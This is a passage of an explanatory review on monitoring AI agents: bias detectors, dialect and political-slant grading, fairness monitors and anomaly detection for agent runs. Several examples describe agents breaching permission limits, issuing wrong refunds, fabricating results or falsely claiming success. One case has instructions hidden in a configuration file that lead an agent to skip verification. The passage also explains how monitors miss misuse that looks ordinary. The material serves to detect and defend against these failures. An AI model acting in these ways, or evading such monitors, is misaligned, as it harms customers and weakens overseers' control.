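Fan and colleagues trained their detector first on reasoning written by a larger model, then on pairs of its own correct and incorrect answers. They compared it with other detectors on five datasets of biased and harmless text, and the table gives averages over the five. They report accuracy and false alarms. The last column is what remains after subtracting both from 100%, which should consist almost entirely of missed bias.

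| Detector | Correct | Harmless text flagged | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen classifier | 60% | 13% | 27% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 53% | 4% | 43% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 59% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o as judge, with the written rules | 74% | 9% | 17% |
| BiasGuard | 76% | 9% | 15% |

These percentages are shares of all texts, so the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless texts wrongly flagged, would be higher. The averages also combine very different results across datasets. The ToxiGen classifier was 90% accurate on the dataset it was trained for but only 41% accurate on one with subtler insults. On another dataset, GPT-4o without the rules wrongly flagged 40% of all texts.

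Most of the improvement came from the rules. Adding them to GPT-4o's prompt raised its average accuracy by 15 percentage points, and BiasGuard's average was less than two points higher. BiasGuard had the highest accuracy on three of the five datasets, but on a fourth it scored 74%, while the larger model that supplied its training examples scored 94% with the same rules. A deployer could therefore start by writing clear rules for an existing judge.

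The comparison is somewhat unfair to the guard models and OpenAI's service, because their policies cover hateful or unsafe content but not every stereotype. BiasGuard also had an advantage on two of the datasets because its training examples came from them. Fan and colleagues add that nobody can verify BiasGuard's written reasoning, so its verdict may be wrong even when its explanation is convincing.

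### Dialect and reclaimed words

A detector of biased language can treat groups unequally. The best-known early evidence concerns African American English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that features of this dialect correlated with "toxic" labels in widely used datasets, and that models trained on them learned the association. According to a review of the field, *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), the models were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in the dialect. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same tendency in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets.

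Those classifiers are now old, but the problem persists in language models. For *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 35 pairs of texts with the same content, one in Standard American English and one in African American English. He asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about them. On average, the models called the African American English version toxic 9 percentage points more often and angry 15 points more often. The toxicity gap appeared in 18 of the 19 models and the anger gap in all of them, though the anger gap was statistically significant in only nine. Because Törnberg wrote the texts himself and used only 20 pairs for the toxicity and anger questions, the gaps could differ in real messages.

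If a shop used such a model to monitor its chats, some customers would trigger more alarms than others for the same complaint, and nobody could tell from a single alarm. Törnberg warns that comparing the model's labels with a small human-labelled sample is also unlikely to reveal the difference. Tests that change only names could be misleading, because all 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as slightly more hireable than people with white-associated names, but rated texts in African American English as much less hireable, by 31 points on average.

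Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because members of a group may use a word with pride or affection that others use to attack them. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested detectors on 300 social media posts containing slurs for Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. Chance and Chang measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

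κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of cases on which two sets of labels agree, and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than expected by chance. If two people agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6.

Agreement between the detectors and the communities' majority labels ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. It was lowest for the slur against Black people, where nearly every system did worse than chance. About 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed sense, so always answering "reclaimed" would be about 59% accurate. Only two systems, both from OpenAI and given extra definitions in the prompt, were more accurate than that. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

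Some of these scores exaggerate the failure. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard do not classify slurs as reclaimed or derogatory, so Chance and Chang counted any safety flag as "derogatory". WildGuard's designers also meant it for exchanges with a language model, not for standalone posts. The annotators also had an advantage because they were instructed to assume that each post's author belonged to the group. A monitor often lacks this information, so even identifying demeaning language sometimes requires evidence outside the text.

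Written policy can help a little. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy that reclaimed language is not a violation. They attribute the gain to ShieldGemma scoring all posts lower, not to better judgment. But the average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and only 0.06 for derogatory ones, so ShieldGemma may have become slightly better at telling them apart. It also became more likely to miss real abuse.

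Small changes in wording can affect what a moderation service flags, even without slurs or dialect. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase political comments from Reddit. OpenAI's moderation service then flagged only 35% of the comments it had flagged before. When the researchers checked 100 harmful comments by hand, they found that paraphrasing had made only 16 harmless, so most of the comments the service stopped flagging were probably still harmful. OpenAI may have updated the service since then.

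### Grading political slant

Political slant can be obvious in a single answer, for example when a model presents an opinion as its own. It is harder to detect an omission, because the grader has to know what a balanced answer would include. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes an LLM judge, GPT-5 thinking, that scores each response from 0 to 1 for five kinds of slant:

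- dismissing the user's political view;
- amplifying the user's political language;
- expressing political opinions as the model's own;
- covering one side while leaving out another legitimate view;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI wrote roughly 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The worst scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. The models were nearly neutral on mild questions but showed moderate slant on charged ones, especially charged liberal ones. The reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity also scored above zero, so a small positive score is not clear evidence of slant.

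OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. This figure does not measure how often ChatGPT's political answers are slanted, because most conversations are not about politics. 0.01% of all responses would be 0.2% of the political ones if one response in 20 were political, and 10% if one in 1,000 were. The estimate also depends on how many slanted answers the judge misses, and OpenAI does not report a miss rate. OpenAI designed the test around US English, left out answers that use web search, and used its own model to judge its own products.

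Other kinds of slant appear only when someone compares answers. A model might write a persuasive essay for one party and a reluctant summary for the other, and each would look acceptable alone. Anthropic tests for this by giving its models paired requests from opposing political perspectives and comparing the responses.

Comparing two responses still requires a definition of fairness. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 regraded a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had already graded. GPT-5 sometimes called a pair of responses even-handed even though one of them only sounded helpful and did not do what the user asked. Claude and GPT-5 differed most on responses from Llama 4.

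### Whose labels define the right answer

A detector's accuracy is measured against labels that people assign, and people disagree about what is biased. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) studied how annotators' beliefs and identities affect their ratings of toxic language. Annotators who held more racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The study also found that Perspective API, then a popular toxicity detector, matched the ratings of some groups of annotators better than others.

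Instructions to annotators can also change the labels. In the 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, annotators who were told a tweet's likely dialect were significantly less likely to call it offensive. Part of the error was therefore in the labels, and a classifier that reproduced them perfectly would have reproduced the error.

OpenAI graded political slant against its own standard of objectivity, which users might not share. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in language models' answers on contentious topics. OpenAI's score does not measure perceived slant, so a low score does not show that users would consider an answer neutral.

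People agree more when the question is narrow. Achara and Chhabra's annotators reached a kappa of 0.96 when labelling explicitly political Reddit comments as left- or right-leaning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* reports a kappa of 0.74 between two of its researchers, who judged whether a model's reasoning cited a particular factor. These figures do not show how well people would agree on whether a remark is demeaning, a judgement that depends more on their values and on who they think is speaking.

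Guard models also disagree with each other. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three of them on the same texts. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 between Llama Guard and MD-Judge and 0.30 between Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard. The models have different policies, and Llama Guard's policy gives particular weight to privacy and intellectual property. A shop that replaced one guard model with another could therefore change which messages it blocks without changing its own rules.

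## Finding bias across many decisions

To check for bias, a monitor can compare the agent's decisions in the same case under different names, or its decisions about many real people.

### Rerunning a case with a different name

Suppose a hiring agent rejects an applicant with a typically female name. A counterfactual rerun tests whether the agent would have treated a man with the same résumé differently.

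1. The monitor saves everything the agent received, including the results of its tool calls.
2. It makes a copy in which only the group marker differs. This usually means changing the name and pronouns wherever they appear.
3. It runs the agent on both versions, with the saved tool results in place of live tools. Otherwise the agent might send a second rejection email or look up a person who does not exist.
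4. It repeats each version several times and compares how often the agent offers an interview.

Each rerun takes about as much compute as the original run, and checking one decision with ten repeats of each version takes 20 runs. The agent may also call a tool it did not use the first time, and the monitor will have no saved result for that call.

The repeats are necessary because a model can answer the same input differently. If an agent offers an applicant an interview in half of its runs whatever the name, a single run of each version will give different results half the time. Even ten repeats give weak evidence about one applicant. If the agent offers an interview in eight of ten runs with the man's name and five of ten with the woman's, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three.

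It is usually better to spread the runs over many cases. Suppose a monitor runs 1,000 résumés once under each name, and the decision differs for 80 of them. If these differences were random, about 40 would favour each name. A split of 55 to 25 would arise by chance only about once in a thousand tests, so it is good evidence of bias. The gap in interview rates would be 3 percentage points. But the split does not show which of the 55 applicants lost an interview because of their name.

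Changing the name on a résumé can change the applicant's apparent age, social class, religion or country of birth as well as their apparent group. The rest of the résumé may also no longer fit the name, for example if it lists a women's football team. Using several names for each group reduces the influence of any one name, but not of associations that all those names share. Changing names can also miss a bias that other markers reveal, such as the dialect bias that Törnberg found.

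In *LangFair*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) describe open-source software that makes such comparisons in batches, on prompts that a deployer has sampled from its own service. The software searches each prompt for words that refer to gender, race or ethnicity. If it finds any, it creates versions of the prompt that differ only in those words and compares the sentiment and wording of the responses. The search could miss a prompt that indicates gender, race or ethnicity only through a name, unless the deployer adds names to the word list. Responses to the same prompt also vary somewhat, so the deployer needs to measure that variation first. The paper reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well these measures detect real bias.

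### How many decisions it takes to find a gap

A monitor can also compare how the agent treats different people. Suppose a hiring agent selects 30% of men and 25% of women for interview, and the two groups are equally qualified. The number of decisions needed from each group in a fixed-size test is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates. The figure 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the rates are equal, and 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap (its power). With rates of 0.30 and 0.25, n is about 1,250.

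By then, the agent has rejected about 60 women who would have got an interview if women were selected at the men's rate, and the test still has a one in five chance of missing the gap. Smaller gaps take much longer to find. Detecting the difference between interview rates of 30% and 27% would require about 3,550 decisions per group.

The agent in this example would also pass the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US hiring guidelines that treats a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Here the ratio is 25/30, or 83%. The rule can also flag a difference of only two people. If an agent selects six of 20 men and four of 20 women, the ratio is 67%.

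### Updating the estimate after every decision

A sequential monitor updates its estimate of a gap, such as a gap in selection rates, as decisions arrive, so it can detect a large gap early. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that also reports how uncertain the estimate is.

1. The monitor pairs each decision about a man with one about a woman.
2. It scores the pair +1 if the agent selected only the man, −1 if it selected only the woman, and 0 otherwise.
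3. The average score is the estimated gap.
4. The monitor adds and subtracts a margin of error, √(2 ln(2/δ) / t), where t is the number of pairs and δ is the accepted chance of error.
5. When the next pair is complete, it repeats the calculation.

If the scores of the first 400 pairs add up to 24, the estimated gap is 6 percentage points. With δ at 5%, the margin is 13.6 points, so the interval runs from −7.6 to 19.6. If the agent selects only the man in the next pair, the estimate rises to 25/401, or 6.2 points, and the interval narrows very slightly. An operator could set an alarm to go off when the whole interval lies above zero, or above a gap the company tolerates.

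However, this alarm is unreliable if the monitor checks it after every pair. The interval is pointwise, which means it has at least a 95% chance of containing the true gap at any one moment, but each check is another opportunity for error. Henzinger and colleagues prove that, for a fair coin, the interval around the average is very likely to be right at any chosen toss but certain to be wrong at some point in an endless series of tosses. In the same way, a perfectly fair agent would eventually trigger a false alarm.

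The solution is an interval they call uniform. With 95% probability, it contains the true gap at all times, including in the future. It has to be wider than the pointwise interval. By their formulas, the margin for a gap in selection rates falls to 5 points after about 2,950 pairs with the pointwise interval, but only after about 15,300 with the uniform one. If the true gap were 5 points, about 765 women would have lost an interview by then. Both pair counts are well above 1,250, partly because these margins allow for any selection rates, including those that produce the most variation.

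The group's earlier monitors had only the pointwise guarantee. These include the monitors in *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) and in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023), which covers decisions that change the population over time. The experiments in the 2025 paper also used pointwise intervals.

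Those experiments simulated bank loans and college admissions. When the monitor had full information, each update took an average of 13 to 54 millionths of a second, and its intervals were centred on the true values. A second lending test hid details such as credit scores, so the method had to allow for past events having unobserved effects on later ones for about 170,000 steps. Reducing the margin of error for the gap in approval rates from 100 percentage points to 10 would have taken about a trillion observations. The guarantee is practical when cases are independent or fully recorded, but it could be useless for an agent whose hidden memory links one customer's case to the next.

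### Betting against a fair agent

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes a faster way to monitor continuously. An imaginary sceptic starts with $1 and bets on each pair of decisions, one about a man and one about a woman. Suppose she always stakes 12.5% of her money on the agent favouring the man. Her money grows by 12.5% if the agent selects only the man, shrinks by 12.5% if it selects only the woman, and otherwise stays the same.

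If the agent selects both groups at the same rate, she has no advantage, and the chance that she ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. A monitor can therefore calculate her winnings after every pair and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm no matter how often it checks.

With selection rates of 30% and 25%, she would reach $20 after roughly 960 pairs on average. By then, about 48 women would have missed an interview. This assumes she knew the best stake in advance. The actual method takes longer because it starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it as results come in. Halving the gap makes the expected wait at least four times as long, according to a bound that Chugg and colleagues prove.

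Experiments on credit and census data compared betting with ordinary tests. Repeating an ordinary test after each new batch of decisions occasionally found a gap sooner than betting, but its false alarm rate was far above the intended 1% to 10%. Halving the permitted error rate for each new batch corrected this but usually made detection slower than betting. In another experiment, an unfair model replaced a fair one after 400 decisions. Betting still kept false alarms within the limit, but the corrected ordinary test's false alarm rate sometimes exceeded 10%. Betting guarantees an eventual alarm only if a gap persists, so it may miss a temporary one.

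Deployers may want to ignore very small gaps, but this also delays alarms for larger ones. For a true gap of 5 points, a tolerance of 2 points makes the expected wait about 2.8 times as long, because the test has to detect the remaining 3 points. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026) ran sequential tests on a fixed set of cases and often got no verdict when the gap was close to the tolerance. Access to the model's scores as well as its decisions made some audits much shorter, but it helped little in these close cases.

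### Alarms without a margin of error

FairMon (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) is a simpler tool that plots each group's rates as decisions arrive. It is designed so that people without training in formal methods can write the rules. For example, a one-line rule can raise an alarm when two groups' selection rates differ by more than 10 percentage points.

The tool does not calculate confidence intervals, so an operator cannot tell from an alarm whether a gap could be due to chance. It offers smoothing, which pulls a rate towards an expected value when there is little data. If an agent has rejected the only two applicants from a small group, the raw selection rate is 0%. Smoothing with an expected rate of 30%, given the weight of ten applicants, would raise it to 3/12, or 25%. This prevents some false alarms but does not show how uncertain the 25% is.

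Baumeister and colleagues tried FairMon on COMPAS, a system that predicts reoffending, and on Google Play's moderation decisions for December 2025. More than 90% of Google Play's decisions on Italian and English content were automated throughout the month. For German, the share often fell below 80% but neared 100% at weekends. The researchers suggest that a shortage of moderators fluent in some languages may be part of the reason. The gap does not show which users were treated worse, since human moderators may be more accurate or just slower, and the content may also have differed between languages. The appendix prints a COMPAS rule in place of the Google Play rule, so readers cannot check exactly what FairMon calculated. The paper also does not measure how often FairMon's alarms are right.

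### Choosing what should be equal

The monitors described so far check for demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates across groups. Another standard, equal opportunity, requires equal rates only among people who deserved a favourable decision, such as qualified applicants. If a larger share of one group's applicants is qualified, an agent can satisfy one standard and fail the other.

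Equal opportunity is harder to monitor. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that it required significantly more data, because only the deserving cases count. Someone must also establish who was deserving, and a company rarely learns how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

No choice of threshold or training method can make every measure equal. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved this in 2016 for systems that give people risk scores. Suppose an agent estimates the risk that a refund claim is fraudulent. Three requirements seem reasonable:

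- The scores are calibrated in each group, so that 20% of claims with a score of 0.2 are fraudulent.
- Fraudulent claims have the same average score, x, in both groups.
- Honest claims have the same average score, y, in both groups.

Let p be the share of a group's claims that are fraudulent. Calibration means that the average score over all the group's claims equals p, so px + (1 − p)y = p. This can be rearranged as

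(1 − p)y = p(1 − x).

Since x and y are the same for both groups, the equation can hold for two different values of p only if y = 0 and x = 1. Then every honest claim scores 0 and every fraudulent one scores 1, which is perfect prediction. If prediction is imperfect and the groups have different rates of fraud, at least one requirement must fail.

Chouldechova published a similar result for yes-or-no decisions in 2017. It follows from the definitions of the error rates:

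false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall.

If precision and recall are the same for both groups but p differs, the false positive rates must differ, unless the system makes no false positives. The table gives an invented example.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent claims | 200 | 100 |
| Fraudulent claims flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Honest claims flagged | 80 | 40 |
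| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| Recall | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 80 of 800 = 10% | 40 of 900 = 4.4% |

A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but an honest customer in group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged. If the shop changes the agent to equalise the false positive rates, precision or recall will become unequal.

A monitor that raises an alarm for any difference in these three measures will therefore raise one for every imperfect system whose groups have different base rates. The deployer has to decide which differences matter before setting the alarm. The false positive rate is a sensible choice if the main concern is harm to honest customers. The deployer also needs to check the base rates, because investigators who examine one group's claims more closely will probably find more fraud in that group.

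### Missing data, small groups and mixed tasks

Comparing real people requires knowing which group each belongs to, and many companies do not record race, religion or disability. A monitor could infer group membership from names or addresses, but errors make gaps look smaller. If the groups are the same size and 20% of the people in each are misclassified, selection rates of 30% and 25% appear as 29% and 26%. Detecting that smaller gap takes about 3,470 decisions per group instead of 1,250. Recording group membership creates a privacy risk, and Baumeister and colleagues leave privacy protections for FairMon to future work. Counterfactual reruns do not need this information about real people because the monitor sets the group marker itself.

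Groups defined by several characteristics, such as older women from one ethnic minority, may be very small. Suppose such a group makes up 1% of applicants and the agent selects 25% of them, compared with 30% of everyone else. To detect this difference, a fixed-size test would need about 600 decisions about the group, or about 60,000 applications in total.

Testing many groups makes this worse. Two genders, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. If the agent is fair and the monitor compares each combination with everyone else at the 5% significance level, it will raise about two false alarms on average. A standard correction divides the 5% by 40, which raises the number of applications needed to about 126,000. Most companies will never have that many, so reruns may be the only practical test for small groups.

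Bias is also hard to measure when an agent does many kinds of work, because its decisions may not be comparable. Suppose a shop's agent approves 90% of refund requests for kettles and 50% of those for phones, whatever the customer's group. If 80% of group A's requests are for kettles and 80% of group B's are for phones, the overall approval rates are 82% and 58%. A monitor that combined all requests would report a gap of 24 points, even though the agent approved both groups' requests at the same rate for each product.

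Comparing requests within each product removes this false gap, but leaves fewer decisions in each comparison. It could also hide real bias if the agent influences the category, for example by classifying one group's complaints as "customer damage" more often. An assistant that both writes emails and books travel may have no outcome shared across its tasks beyond rough measures, such as whether it completed the task or how long it took. Rerunning the same request under two names still allows a comparison, but if the results are long texts, someone has to judge whether one is worse.

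## Detecting anomalous actions

Anomaly detection looks for departures from an agent's normal behaviour. A monitor builds a baseline from records of many ordinary runs, which show which tools the agent calls, in what order and how often. Nobody has to list the possible failures in advance, but the unusual behaviour it detects may be harmless.

### Unusual, harmful and forbidden

An action can be unusual in three ways:

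- A single event is odd wherever it occurs, such as a $6,000 refund in a shop whose most expensive product costs $900.
- An event is odd only in its context. Closing a music app is ordinary, but not halfway through a request to look up new songs.
- Every event is ordinary but the sequence is odd, for example when an agent issues a refund and only then looks up the order.

Any of these could turn out to be harmless, and ordinary behaviour can be harmful.

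| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | The agent checks the order and refunds a broken kettle | The agent asks customers with foreign-sounding names for extra photographs, as it always has |
| Unusual | The order look-up is down, so the agent correctly confirms the purchase from the courier's records | The agent sends 40 refunds to one gift card |

A perfect anomaly detector would flag both cases in the bottom row and neither in the top row. It would raise a false alarm about a correct but new solution, and miss routine errors, habitual biases and false claims of success from an agent that regularly makes them. Collecting more runs does not help, because a larger baseline describes the bad habit more accurately.

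An agent breaches its permissions when it acts outside its allowed scope, whether or not the action is unusual or harmful. To detect breaches reliably, a monitor needs a written scope that lists the tools, data and amounts the agent may use. Suppose the scope allows refunds of up to $100. In a shop where most refunds are about $20, a $95 refund is unusual but permitted. If the agent issues a $120 refund every day, each one is a breach, even though none is unusual. A fixed rule can catch these breaches by comparing every refund with the limit, whereas a baseline of normal behavior can reveal a breach only if it is also unusual.

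### Measuring the distance from normal

The simplest detectors count how many standard deviations a run lies from the average:

z = (x − μ) / σ.

Here x is a measurement from the run, such as the number of tool calls, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over past runs. Suppose runs average 8 tool calls with a standard deviation of 2. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and makes 15 calls, z is (15 − 8)/2 = 3.5, which is above a typical alarm threshold of 3. If it uses an authorised payment tool to refund the wrong person and makes 8 calls, z is 0. No threshold on the number of calls can separate that misuse from sound runs, because the number is exactly average.

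A monitor can also look for unusual combinations. The Mahalanobis distance does this by allowing for the correlations between measurements. For two measurements with correlation ρ, it is

d = √[(z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)].

Runs with more tool calls usually take longer, so suppose ρ is 0.9. If a run has 11 calls (1.5 standard deviations above average) and its duration is also 1.5 standard deviations above average, d is 1.5. If its duration is instead 1.5 standard deviations below average, d is 6.7, although neither value is unusual alone. The mistaken refund would still pass if it took an ordinary amount of time.

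To take account of each step's meaning, a monitor can convert its text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a plan and used three standard detectors to look for outliers. Their F1 scores were 0.53, 0.55 and 0.69, while flagging every plan would have scored about 0.63. Averaging makes a single odd step harder to detect, because one step in ten contributes only a tenth of the average.

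### Learning the structure of normal runs

An autoencoder is a neural network trained to compress its input into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the input from that list. If it trains only on sound runs, it should rebuild similar runs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor measures the reconstruction error, usually the average squared difference between the input and the rebuilt version, and flags runs with a large error.

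Advani built an autoencoder that reads the steps in order and also checks whether the plan suits the task. Its training objective is

total loss = mismatch loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss.

The mismatch loss is low when the network places a task close to its own plan and far from the plans for other tasks. The reconstruction loss is low when the network can rebuild the sequence of steps. On validation data, F1 was 0.82 with only the mismatch loss, 0.75 with only the reconstruction loss and 0.92 with both.

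The network trained on 5,752 sound plans. Its main test had 1,000 sound plans and 836 anomalous ones. GPT-5 made the anomalous plans by adding one to three unsuitable steps to sound ones. The network's F1 score was 0.88 on one collection and 0.94 on the other. It wrongly flagged about 5% of the sound plans, judging by the reported precision and recall. If 50 of 1,000 runs had failures like these, it would find about 45 and raise nearly 50 false alarms.

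These anomalies may be easier to detect than real failures. Adding steps makes a plan longer, so the network may have learned to use length as a cue. GPT-5 also produced the anomalies used to set the alarm threshold, so the threshold may not suit other kinds of failure.

Advani also tested the detector on two external datasets. Recall was 86% on 3,802 runs from a security benchmark and 92% on 184 logs from multi-agent systems. Both datasets contained only failures, so these results do not show how often the detector would raise false alarms on such systems.

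The network took 32 milliseconds per plan on a GPU and 161 on a CPU, while LLM judges took 557 to 735. One judge, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was slightly more accurate, with an F1 of 0.95 compared with the network's 0.92 on the two collections combined. The network's F1 fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on those with 11 or more, because it compresses every plan into 128 numbers regardless of length.

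### Training on faulty runs

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on labelled examples of both faulty and sound runs. They count three kinds of fault as anomalies: failing the task, wasting steps, and carrying on when the task is finished or impossible. This is closer to error detection than to comparison with a baseline, so it can catch a common error if the training data contains similar ones.

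All the faulty runs were synthetic. The researchers changed one step of a successful run, for example by inserting a loop or a wrong tool argument, and had a language model write the steps that followed. They paired each faulty run with its original, which gave 63,484 runs in total. People reviewed 500 of them and agreed with the fault category in 96.2% of cases and with the location of the error in 94.5%.

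The trained model, a version of Qwen3 4B, had an F1 of 81.8%, averaged over sound and faulty runs. The same model without this training scored 70.4%. The trained model identified the faulty step and gave a sufficiently similar description of the error in 53.8% of cases, while none of the four untrained models exceeded 10%. The untrained models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so the comparison does not show whether a small trained model can outperform a strong LLM judge.

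The training also helped on an unfamiliar kind of task. Liu, Zhang and colleagues trained a version without any runs of agents in simulated physical environments, then tested it on such runs. Its F1 was 83.1%, almost the same as the 83.8% of a model that had trained on them, but it located the error in 38.3% of cases, compared with 52.5% for the other model.

However, the faults in the new domain came from the same procedure as those in the training data. Only the faulty runs had endings written by the language model, so the detector may partly have learned to recognise that model's writing. To find out, researchers would need to test it on runs that went wrong naturally. The detector would check a run every few steps and, if it found an error, return the agent to the point before it, but the paper does not report how long a check takes.

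### Learning the normal order of tools

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns rules that a person can read, whereas an autoencoder's score does not show what was unusual about a run. The system needs only the tool calls and results recorded at the gateway between the agent and its tools.

1. It collects normal runs and assigns each tool to a level according to when the agent calls it. Tools that the agent can call in either order share a level.
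2. It splits each run into short chains that follow the levels. For a clinic's agent, one such chain might read the symptoms, match them to a department and open that department's checklist.
3. A language model summarises the conditions under which each chain occurs, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics.
4. When a new run arrives, the system checks whether its chains have occurred before. If they have, it then checks whether the conditions hold.

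If the clinic's agent opened a checklist before reading the symptoms, the run would fail the check on order. If the agent sent a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department, the run would pass that check, because the sequence of actions is familiar, but fail the check on conditions.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues tested this on a clinic agent and a company purchasing agent, with 300 constructed anomalies for each. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, the system had an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.850 and 0.842 when it judged the runs without the learned rules. The rules helped most when the actions came in a familiar order but their meaning was wrong. In the clinic test, the system caught 148 of 150 such anomalies with the rules, compared with 113 without them. Replacing DeepSeek-V3 with Gemma 3 27B lowered the system's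 F1 to 0.814 and 0.739.

The other 150 anomalous sequences for each agent were both new and malicious. The benchmark has no separate category for new but harmless sequences, so its results give little indication of how often the system would stop an agent that had found a better method.

The researchers also tested their system on a technology company's vulnerability-detection agent, using attacks staged by an internal team. In one attack, the team hid instructions in a configuration file. After reading the file, the agent wrote its report before running the verification step that should have come first. The system caught 132 of 140 attacks on the sequence of steps. The researchers report this as 94.3% accuracy, but it is recall, and they give no false alarm rate for this trial.

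A baseline built from tool calls also omits any action missing from the tool log. *AgentSpy* (2026) notes that the log may not include the actions of helper scripts.

### Warning before the run ends

A monitor that waits until a run ends cannot prevent an error partway through. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a monitor that updates its score after every step.

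1. It turns each step into numbers that describe the text, the action, the time taken and any errors.
2. A small network, trained only on healthy runs, predicts the numbers for the next step.
3. The monitor compares the prediction with what happened and converts the difference into a standardised surprise, z.
4. It adds the surprise to a running total, S, after subtracting an allowance, κ, for ordinary variation:

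S = max(0, previous S + z − κ).

5. It raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, which Dubey set to allow alarms on about 5% of healthy runs.

If the allowance is 0.5 and every step has a surprise of 1.5, the total rises by 1 per step. With a threshold of 5, the alarm goes off at the sixth step, although no single step was very unusual. The running total can therefore detect a slow change, but only after several steps.

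The study covers 2,823 runs by three small open models and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In most of the tests, Dubey inserted the faults deliberately. Across nine sets of runs, the monitor caught between 48% and 100% of loops and between 17% and 100% of cascading tool errors, but at most 20% of cases in which a search returned the wrong document. An agent that receives the wrong document may behave exactly as it would with the right one.

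Natural failures were much harder to detect than inserted faults. Of 30 runs with unusually random model settings, 11 failed without interference. Seven of these ended without an answer, and three contained a fabricated count. The monitor caught one of the three fabrications, and its AUROC over the failures was between 0.31 and 0.42, below chance. Even after recalibration for the random settings, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. These are very few cases, but they suggest that results on inserted faults can be far too optimistic. A simple check for a missing final answer caught all seven runs that ended without one.

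On a separate benchmark of safe and unsafe runs, the monitor had no written list of what was allowed, but it flagged 51% of the runs in which an agent used excessive privileges, evidently because they looked unusual. It flagged only 4% of the runs in which the problem was inaccurate information.

LLM judges can cover some of these gaps. Dubey tested Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge on one set of runs. It detected all 21 sudden changes of goal but only 18% of the cases with corrupted tool results, whereas the monitor caught every corrupted result. The monitor adds less than a millisecond to each step, so a deployer can run it on all of them.

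### One detector and five kinds of failure

Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (*LumiMAS*, 2025; presented at AAMAS 2026) tested the same anomaly detectors on hallucination, bias and three kinds of attack. Their results allow a direct comparison of how different failures change an agent's behaviour.

They built three autoencoders for each application. The first received 35 measurements of each agent's behavior, such as running time, number of tool calls, errors and output length. The second received embeddings of the text that the agents' language models wrote. The third combined the compressed output of the other two. They simulated more than 2,000 runs without failures per application and trained the autoencoders on the logs. They then used 200 more runs to set the alarm thresholds and another 200 for testing, with failures in half of each set.

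The agents used GPT-4o-mini. The table compares the combined autoencoder with an LLM judge, GPT-4o, which received the text of each agent's input and output.

| Failure | Autoencoder: recall | Autoencoder: false positives | Autoencoder: F1 | Judge: recall | Judge: false positives | Judge: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 65% | 12% | 0.73 | 21% | 6% | 0.33 |
| Bias | 65% | 33% | 0.66 | 93% | 11% | 0.91 |
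| Malicious instructions in the user's prompt | 84% | 24% | 0.80 | 90% | 49% | 0.75 |
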